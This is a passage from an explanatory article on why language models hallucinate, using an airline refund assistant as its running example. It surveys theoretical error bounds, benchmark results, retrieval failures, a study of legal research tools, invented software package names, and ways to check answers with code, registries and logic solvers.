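Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question *c*, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know". In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues derive the third term as 6 ln(3*N*/γ)/√*N*, where γ is the probability that the bound fails. Setting γ to 1% and rounding up gives a numerator of 35 + 6 ln *N*. They also construct a calibrated model that, with 99% probability, has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√*N*.

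With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the two formulas give:

| Training examples | Third term | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | no limit (the bound is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With a hundred million training examples about birthdays, the usual summary is a fair approximation: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The summary is far too strong for a million examples.

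The summary also doesn't make clear what the 20% refers to. Suppose the data has ten examples, eight with Einstein's birthday and one each for two strangers. The singleton rate is 20% of the examples, even though two of the three people appear only once. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data. If they ask about strangers more often, the model will make more mistakes.

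In experiments reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the relationship's exact coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its size and the data, so they treat the relationship as qualitative. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an extra assumption, the original bound's error term grows with the amount of training data until the bound no longer rules anything out.

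A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee good recall either. Authors' web pages, CVs and reference lists mention most publications several times, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Poor models can also fail on tasks that need no memory. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, perhaps because it processes the word as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

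Repetition can even make errors more likely if a fact has changed. If travel sites have copied last year's Saver rules hundreds of times, the model will fluently repeat those outdated rules. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every statement in the training data is valid.

### Ways out of the bound

The inequality holds for every language model, but it forces errors only when δ is small. OpenAI therefore argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Its counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The system answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

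OpenAI presents this as a reply to Xu and colleagues, among others, but the two results answer different questions. Xu and colleagues ask what a model can compute, and by their definition the database system fails whenever it replies "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. Kalai and colleagues ask how often a model goes wrong on facts like those in its training data. That error rate doesn't depend on computability, since a table of birthdays is easy to store and look up. A refund assistant can therefore fall outside the scope of the diagonal argument and still make errors because of gaps in its training data.

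The optimistic result from Suzuki and colleagues is compatible with both. Their proof uses a learner called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer it sees and returns an empty text for anything else. As the training data grows, the share of unseen questions and the singleton rate both shrink towards zero, so the lower bound from Kalai and colleagues does too. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no method can work with much less data than the memorizer in the worst case.

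They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits of computability. That seems right, but it doesn't help when the only source for a birthday is one obituary. Nobody can collect a hundred more independent examples of that fact, so the practical solution is for the model to abstain or look it up.

### Why models guess, and what two answers reveal

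Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns a point and wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score it below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

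"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns zero, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

To test the idea, they ran four models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first one. Otherwise it abstains. With no scoring rule in the question, these were the results:

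| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so rounding may put them off by a point.)

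The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one third for Claude. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But with a one-point penalty, the safeguard raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the safeguard raised the score to 0.30. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so the safeguard had the model choose the better of its two answers. All four models scored slightly higher with the safeguard than without it. A developer who states the rules therefore has a reason to adopt the safeguard whether or not errors are penalized.

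But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that has firmly learned a wrong date will give that date twice. Even with the safeguard, about 13% of Gemini's definite answers and about 37% of Claude's were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller models, and for these the instructions made a large difference. With no scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini got 16% right and 21% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told to make its best guess if unsure, it got 22% right and 77% wrong. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so abstaining on those questions had been sensible. An advertised error rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what instructions the model was given.

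### Keeping to safe statements

A model could also avoid errors by saying only safe things, and a branch of theory concerns how much it would then have to leave out. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes the basic setup, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" in this setup is an infinite set of texts, which can stand for all the true statements in some possible world. An adversary secretly picks one world from a known collection and reveals its true statements one at a time, eventually revealing every one. After each statement, the system must produce a true statement that the adversary has not yet revealed. The system succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

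If at most one statement in an endless numbered list is false, a system can succeed by always choosing a statement further down the list than any it has seen or produced, because it will choose the false one at most once. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some system succeeds for every countable collection of worlds, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The system in this example leaves out most of what is true. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, also require breadth, which means the system must eventually be able to produce every true statement not yet revealed, and no false ones. This is impossible for the numbered list. The adversary can hold back statement 1 while revealing the others in turn. If the system never rules statement 1 out, the adversary makes it the false one, and the system stays wrong forever.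 If the system rules it out, the adversary reveals that it is true and holds back another statement. If this repeats forever, every statement turns out to be true, but the system has wrongly ruled out statements infinitely many times.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that a system can't achieve breadth unless it can eventually identify which world it is in, and earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin shows that this identification is usually impossible. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse, where a model produces only a narrow range of valid outputs.

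A system's breadth can fall between total and almost none. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures the share of true statements that a system produces, and gives an algorithm that always achieves a share above zero. Panigrahi and colleagues report that a later algorithm achieves one half for every countable collection, which is the best possible because the adversary may reveal the other half first. They also study systems that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. Allowing these errors makes generation possible for some uncountable collections where it was otherwise impossible, but for others no system can guarantee even one correct statement.

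These systems can choose what to say, whereas a customer service assistant has to address the question it is asked. When a passenger asks about flight 218, the assistant can't reply with a safe fact about another flight. It can only answer or abstain, so the more careful it is, the fewer questions it answers.

The adversary's trick also works against hallucination detectors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that is shown only true statements and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces a false one. Suppose the model produces every statement on the numbered list. If the detector raises an alarm because statement 1 has not appeared, the adversary reveals statement 1 and holds back another. If the detector never raises an alarm, the missing statement is false, so the detector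 has missed a hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections where the detector could identify the true world, and most collections don't meet that condition.

Labelled falsehoods remove this obstacle. If the detector eventually sees every statement marked true or false, it can raise an alarm as soon as it finds one that is marked false and that the model produces. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection. (The rule in their proof also raises an alarm when the model omits a true statement, but the proof works once that part is removed.)

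Both results concern only what happens eventually, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs. The positive result also assumes that every false statement will at some point appear with a label, which no airline can arrange. Still, the theory and the experiments they cite both suggest that anyone building a detector should collect examples of wrong answers. The airline should therefore keep the mistakes its graders find, as well as a library of correct answers.

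### How much current models get wrong from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, is a useful test of how well today's models recall facts, which the theorems don't show. It covers six areas, including law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

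Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy when the test began. Converting the published figures into shares of all questions gives:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | the rest |

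The last row combines a 4.2% hallucination rate with Voss's (2026) statement, in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, that this was the lowest rate among models with at least 45% of answers right.

The best accuracy has risen quickly, from 39% in late 2025 to 57% in an Artificial Analysis ranking from spring 2026, 67% in a later ranking, and 79% now. The questions have also become harder, because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy.

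Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but about 13% of its definite answers are wrong, compared with at most about 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini answers exactly 45% of questions correctly, it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its accuracy is higher, that threshold is lower. A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate just by declining to answer, which may be how MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, topped an earlier ranking with a rate of 1%.

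These measured rates may not hold for the airline's own customers, and the airline can't calculate a singleton rate for its topics because it can't see the training data. It can still sort questions by how widely known and how stable the answers are. The city for a major airport code appears in many documents and rarely changes, and a mistake about it will probably do little harm. The assistant could answer that from memory once the airline has tested it on the codes customers ask about. The Saver rules can change at any time, and flight 218 may have been late months after the model's training ended, so the assistant needs the current rulebook and the maintenance log for those questions.

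## Taking facts from external sources

The airline could train its refund assistant further until it reproduces the current rules from memory, or have it look them up each time a customer asks. Looking them up is usually better, but it can fail in other ways.

### Why looking facts up scales better than memorizing them

A counting argument limits how many facts a model can store. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If there are *P* parameters of *b* bits each, the model can exist in at most 2^(*bP*) different versions. A database that gives one of *V* values for each of *N* names can have *V*^*N* different contents. A model design that can memorize any such database needs a separate version for each, so:

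*P* ≥ *N* · log₂*V* / *b*

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove this for databases with several attributes per name, where the logarithms for the attributes are summed. They tested it with data about invented people, each with a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. These four facts take about 31 bits per person. They cite evidence that real models store about 2 bits per parameter, which implies roughly 4 parameters per fact. The small models they trained from scratch needed about 8 parameters per fact to recall 95% of the facts.

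The other theorem concerns a model that can query the database. The model only has to recognize which attribute the user wants, copy the name into a query, and copy the reply into its answer. A single model of fixed size can therefore answer from any database with the same attributes, however many names it contains. In the experiments, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. But a model with access to a source may still answer from memory. With fewer facts, models trained to use the lookup tool memorized the answers instead, and on an unfamiliar database they did worse than a model that gives the same reply to every question.

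A large model could easily hold an airline's rulebook, so storage isn't the main reason to look things up. A more relevant experiment trained existing models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 new facts. Memorizing the facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at an unrelated test of choosing the most plausible end to a sentence. Learning to use a lookup tool instead took fewer than 20 training steps and left the test scores almost unchanged. Lookup also makes corrections easy, because the airline can change a fee by editing one entry in a table.

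Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, apply the idea from the start of training. They do not train the model to predict the values it looks up, so it learns to request facts instead of memorizing them. The resulting models perform competitively with much larger ones on standard benchmarks.

The theorem from Houliston and colleagues assumes that the database always returns the correct value and that questions follow fixed templates. Customers don't write in templates, and most of an airline's documents are ordinary prose.

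### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation takes facts from prose documents. Software first splits the documents into passages and computes a vector for each. A vector is a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. When a customer asks, "Can I get my money back on the Saver ticket I bought on Monday?", the system turns the question into a search query, such as "Saver fare refund conditions". It computes a vector for the query and ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it, often combining this with a keyword search. The system adds the top few passages to the model's input along with the question. The model writes an answer and marks which passage supports each statement, and the website displays those marks as links.

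An answer can go wrong in four places:

- **The source** is wrong or out of date, for example because the dispatcher entered the wrong delay code.
- **The search** doesn't find the right passage.
- **The reading** fails because the model misunderstands the passage, overrides it from memory, or invents a search result that it never received.
- **The citation** doesn't support the sentence it is attached to, even if the sentence is true.

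If none of these happens, and the system has understood the question, the answer is both correct and supported. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they tend to happen together. This gives a limit on the error rate:

P(wrong or unsupported) ≤ P(source) + P(search) + P(reading) + P(citation)

Here is the calculation for the refund assistant, with made-up rates:

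| Where the error occurs | Questions about fare rules | Questions about late flights |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5% | 10% |
| Search | 2% | 3% |
| Reading | 1% | 2% |
| Citation | 1.5% | 2% |
| **Upper limit on the total** | **5%** | **17%** |

At most 5% of answers about fare rules would be wrong or unsupported. If the four kinds of error were independent, 4.9% of answers would contain at least one, which is only slightly below the 5% obtained by adding the four rates. If a tenth of all questions are about late flights, the limit for the assistant as a whole is 6.2%.

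The airline can also use the table to decide where to spend its money. Even with a perfect search engine and a perfect model, the limit for late flights would still be 10%, because the delay codes are unreliable. For fare rules, the search contributes the most to the limit.

The airline can measure each rate separately, using only cases where the earlier steps worked. For example, it can give the model the right passage and count how often the model misreads it. The sum of these rates is still a valid limit. Some of these errors will also do no harm, because the assistant may abstain when the passage is missing.

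### When the search doesn't find the answer

Vector search is useful for finding passages on the right topic but much less useful for telling those passages apart. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* points out that it can't guarantee the right result when several items have similar vectors. This year's Saver rules and last year's may differ by a single number, so their vectors will be almost identical. The airline can avoid this by having ordinary software select the rules by fare code and booking date before the search.

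*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. In the paper, a text is sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A sufficient text can still be wrong. For example, last year's Saver rules would pass this test.

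Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified texts as sufficient or insufficient for answering a question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It then classified the texts for three sets of about 500 questions each. In the Musique set, where questions require combining several facts, it classified 55% of the texts as insufficient, even though the texts came with the questions.

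Adding retrieved text made the models answer more questions correctly, but it also made them abstain less:

| Model (2024) | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 31% |

Without retrieved text, Gemini abstained on every question and so made no errors, which means retrieval can't have reduced its number of wrong answers. These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful to buyers. A supplier who claims that web search reduces errors should give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions, with search on and off.

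The best models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and for others the model filled a gap in the text from memory. These answers don't count as successes for an assistant that must support every statement with a source. If the assistant abstains whenever the text is insufficient, it will lose them.

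### When the model's memory contradicts the source

A model that has memorized an old cancellation fee may receive a rulebook with the new one. Researchers test how models handle such conflicts by changing facts in a document and checking whether the model's answer matches the document or what it memorized. ClashEval (2024) did this in six subject areas.

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, ran a similar test with altered tables in five subject areas, with 20 claims in each group. Depending on how large the alterations were, Claude Sonnet followed the altered table on 80% to 90% of claims when it had tools for querying the table, and on 50% to 80% without them. Adding the words "according to the table" to the question did not solve the problem. Ren's own system, which accepts an answer only if a proof checker can derive it from the tool's output, followed the table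 every time. With groups this small, the difference between 80% and 90% is only two claims, but even 90% would be unacceptable for refunds.

The assistant should always trust the fare table over the model's memory, but other sources, such as delay codes, can be wrong. If a dispatcher enters the code for bad weather but the maintenance log describes a failed pump, a model that relies on the code will repeat the mistake. The airline has to decide in advance which source takes priority and which conflicts the assistant should pass to a human agent.

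### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

By 2023, the main legal research companies were promising lawyers citations they could rely on. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said "we avoid" hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025) tested such claims.

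The researchers tested three products, all of which retrieved documents before answering. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched court decisions and statutes. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's legal editors. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

There were 202 questions, which the researchers registered publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the products look bad:

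- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions where the answer depends on the place or has changed over time
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions that contain a false assumption about the law

They graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that had no citations. To check the grading, a fourth person independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77.

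| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.)

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4, but much more than their advertising implied. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer usable answers, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

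The products displayed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and look for the causes. An answer could have more than one:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, or a later decision had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
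| The model reasoned badly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's false assumption | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw mainly needed a model that read more carefully. Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the Lexis+ AI column adds up to 119%. Summing the rates for each cause would therefore give a hallucination rate of about 20% of all questions, rather than the actual 17%.

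Many of the mistakes were hard to spot. Westlaw described several decisions as holding the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as current law and cited the case that overruled it. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real opinion by another judge, probably because the search had matched the word "judge" and a plaintiff called William Luther.

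### How the suppliers replied

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into court decisions and statutes, and then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI and also hallucinated about twice as often.

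Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of question that its customers rarely ask.

This is a reasonable objection to using 33% as an estimate for everyday work. Magesh and colleagues say their figure isn't meant as one, because they chose difficult questions to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem. But 90% accuracy on ordinary questions leaves one answer in ten inaccurate or incomplete, so Thomson Reuters' own figures also contradict the claim that its product avoids hallucinations. The company warned users on its website that the product could make mistakes.

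LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. It also explained that a "linked" citation is one the user can open through a hyperlink. A citation has no link if the software could not match it to the company's database. Under this definition, the promise in the advertisement was only that linked citations lead to real documents. The answer about Judge Wilgarten cited a real case, so it would have been consistent with that promise.

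In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, however, LexisNexis promoted the study's finding that its product significantly outperformed a rival, Ask Practical Law AI.

### What has changed since 2024

Both companies have since released new products, so the 2024 error rates no longer describe what they sell. Later tests have not replaced those figures. Vals AI, which compares AI products, published a study of legal tools in February 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from it, saying a product upgrade had made the results out of date.

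Vals AI tested legal research separately in October 2025, with 200 questions about US law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* lists the participants as Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. The AI products scored higher than lawyers on accuracy, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and another supplier, vLex, withdrew before publication. A study that lets suppliers withdraw can easily include only those that expect to do well. Scoring higher than lawyers also does not show that a product is free of hallucination.

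The problem still appears in court filings. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters product. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, according to the decision, which is quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

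More basic mistakes are still common. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve material fabricated by AI. Most involve people who represented themselves. Hicks works with the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records.

### What software can enforce

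Ordinary software can catch invented cases and false quotations without understanding any law. To check a citation, it looks up the record number in the database and blocks the answer if no record exists. It can also compare other details, such as the court, the year and the judge. Comparing the judge's name would have caught the mistake about Judge Wilgarten.

Software can check a quotation if the model provides the exact words and the document they come from. The software opens the right version of that document and searches for the words character by character, ignoring differences in spacing and the style of quotation marks. If it doesn't find them, it rejects the quotation. This check would have stopped the false quotations in *Farris*. In an even safer design, the model gives only the positions where the quotation starts and ends, and the software copies the text between them.

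These checks provide a structural guarantee that every quotation on the screen appears in the document named beside it. The guarantee assumes that the software has no bugs and that the database holds a faithful copy of the document. It doesn't cover the quotation's relevance or its meaning in context. One of Westlaw's answers included the claim that a court had recognized users' "full intellectual property protection" for what they created in the online game Second Life. A character-by-character check would have accepted the quotation because those words appear in the decision, but the court was describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

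A filter can also make an answer worse if it removes a citation but leaves the claim. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader couldn't see where the outdated rule came from. They suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote the text, and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. When a check fails, the software should remove the whole statement, or have the model write a new one and check that too.

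The airline could apply all of this to its fare rules. Suppose selecting the rules by fare code and booking date reduces search errors from 2% to 0.2%, and a third of the citation errors are altered quotations, which the software now blocks. The limit on the total then falls from 5% to 2.7%. Most of the remaining 2.7% comes from misread passages and from real quotations that don't support the answer.

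For example, the Saver rules might read, "After 24 hours, a $75 fee applies, unless the airline caused a delay of more than three hours." The assistant could tell the passenger from flight 218 that "a $75 fee applies" and link to the right page. The quotation would pass every check, but the passenger could still lose $75. Displaying the whole sentence would let the passenger see the exception, but a person or program would still have to work out whether it applies.

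## Checking answers by computation and formal proof

An ordinary program can work out whether the exception in the Saver rules applies, and other programs can check the result. A checker is a program outside the model that accepts or rejects an output. Its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong output, which can be exactly zero for certain kinds of error. Checking only an answer's format takes milliseconds but misses most mistakes, while a formal proof can rule out a mistake for every possible input.

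### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding prevents malformed answers during generation. A developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output. Each time the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software sets the probability to zero for every token that would make a permitted output impossible. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% and picks one of the remaining tokens. If the output has to be a date in the form year-month-day, and the model has produced "2026-1", the next character can only be 0, 1 or 2.

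As long as the software lets the model finish, every output has the right form. This structural guarantee says nothing about the content, and a careless grammar can even cause hallucinations. Suppose the assistant has to fill in whether the Saver fee applies:

| Next token | Model's own probability | Only "charged" and "waived" permitted | "Unknown" permitted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 60% | 0% | 63% |
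| charged | 25% | 71% | 26% |
| waived | 10% | 29% | 11% |
| anything else | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The model would probably have abstained without the grammar. Because the grammar allows only two labels, the model has to give a definite answer, and the customer can't tell that the answer is a guess. A grammar for factual questions should therefore always include a way to abstain.

Jev, a model that the start-up TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns decisions and probabilities instead of text. A developer sends it a description of a situation and some questions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the main types of answer are a choice from named options, a score against a rubric, and the probability that a statement is true. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't" hallucinate. Developers define the possible outputs in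 advance, and he says the model never returns one of the wrong type.

Even if that is so, Jev can still choose "charged" when the airline should waive the fee. TypeSafe's training goal is for answers with a probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time, so about one in five of them would be wrong. A wrong label is a hallucination once the airline's software acts on it. The probabilities are still useful, since the software can send doubtful cases to a human agent. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, aptly calls "no hallucinations" in such a system "close to a definitional guarantee". He also warns that a model that produces no text leaves no written reasoning for an auditor to examine.

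TypeSafe's documentation states that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). If a refund requires cancellation within 24 hours, Jev might recognize the request, but ordinary code would have to check whether the customer cancelled in time.

### Checking names and types in code

For a model's program to work, it must follow the grammar of the programming language, and the things it refers to by name must exist. Many programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

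*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that does not exist. Sixteen treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft. Such inventions are dangerous because an attacker can register a harmful package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it, an attack called slopsquatting.

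Here is how often models have invented package names:

| Models | Invented names, as a share of all packages named |
|---|---|
| Commercial models of 2024 | 5.2% |
| Open models of 2024 | 21.7% |
| Five frontier models of 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Eight models in an August 2026 study, Python | 24.7% |
| The same eight with retrieval, Python | 11.5% |

The first three rows come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which takes its 2024 figures from Spracklen and colleagues. The last two rows come from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Some of the models in the second paper were very small, so its rates don't contradict those for frontier models. The best models have hardly improved on the commercial models of 2024.

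Retrieval roughly halved the rate of invented packages for the smaller models, while adjusting the token probabilities inside the model raised it to 32.3%. A registry lookup can be far more effective than either technique. Before installing anything, software can search the registry for each name and block those that aren't there. *PackMonitor* (2026) moves this check into decoding to try to eliminate invented packages altogether.

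A lookup can also reject valid names. Python's standard library needs no installation, and counting its modules as invented packages raised the apparent hallucination rate in the August study from 24.7% to 32.3%. Early versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* had a similar problem because they used outdated package lists. Checking against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

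The more serious limitation is that a package can exist and still be harmful. All five frontier models invented the same 104 names, which would be obvious targets for an attacker. Someone registered about 1% of the hallucinated names within six months, so a lookup would now accept them. An airline would be safer with its own list of approved packages.

Type checking catches a different kind of mistake. The programmer declares that a price is an amount of money and a booking time is a date. If a program subtracts one from the other, the type checker rejects it without running it. But it accepts a program that adds the $75 fee to the refund instead of deducting it, because adding two amounts of money is valid.

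### Running the calculation

GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong when it answered without tools, but any computer can multiply the two numbers correctly. If the model writes `240 - 75` and a Python interpreter runs it, the result is 165 every time. The software should also copy the result directly into the reply so that the model can't alter it.

Running a program rules out mistakes in carrying out its instructions, but the instructions themselves can be wrong. The program `refund = price - 75` gives the right answer for a customer who cancels three days after booking and whose flight was not delayed. For a passenger whose flight the airline delayed by four hours, it gives an answer $75 too low, with no error message. The arithmetic also needs some care. Python stores most decimal fractions approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Programs that handle money usually count in whole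 cents for this reason.

Running a program on a few examples and comparing the results with known answers will catch many wrong formulas, but it only checks the examples someone thought to include.

### Answers that come with a certificate

Some programs return extra data that makes the answer easy to confirm. A satisfiability solver does this for formulas built from statements that are either true or false. The Saver rules need three such statements:

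- L: the customer cancels late, more than 24 hours after booking.
- D: the airline caused a delay of more than three hours.
- F: the $75 fee applies.

The rules then become three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. not L, or D, or F (a late cancellation without such a delay incurs the fee)
2. not F, or L (the fee applies only to late cancellations)
3. not F, or not D (the fee never applies after such a delay)

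The solver finds a situation in which the fee applies, and gives the assignment L true, D false, F true as its certificate. Condition 1 holds because F is true, condition 2 because L is true, and condition 3 because D is false. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver found the assignment or whether the solver has bugs.

We can also ask whether the fee can ever apply to a passenger whose flight the airline delayed. This adds two conditions, D and F, and the solver finds that no assignment satisfies all five. One certificate for this result is a chain of small deductions. Here, condition 3 and D give "not F", which contradicts F. Solvers can write such chains to a file, and a much simpler program can check each step. The chain may be enormous for hard problems, but the checker never has to search.

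If the solver finds neither an assignment nor a chain in the time available, the system has to abstain. Otherwise, the false acceptance rate is zero as long as the simple checker works correctly and the conditions accurately express the airline's rules.

### When the model supplies the evidence

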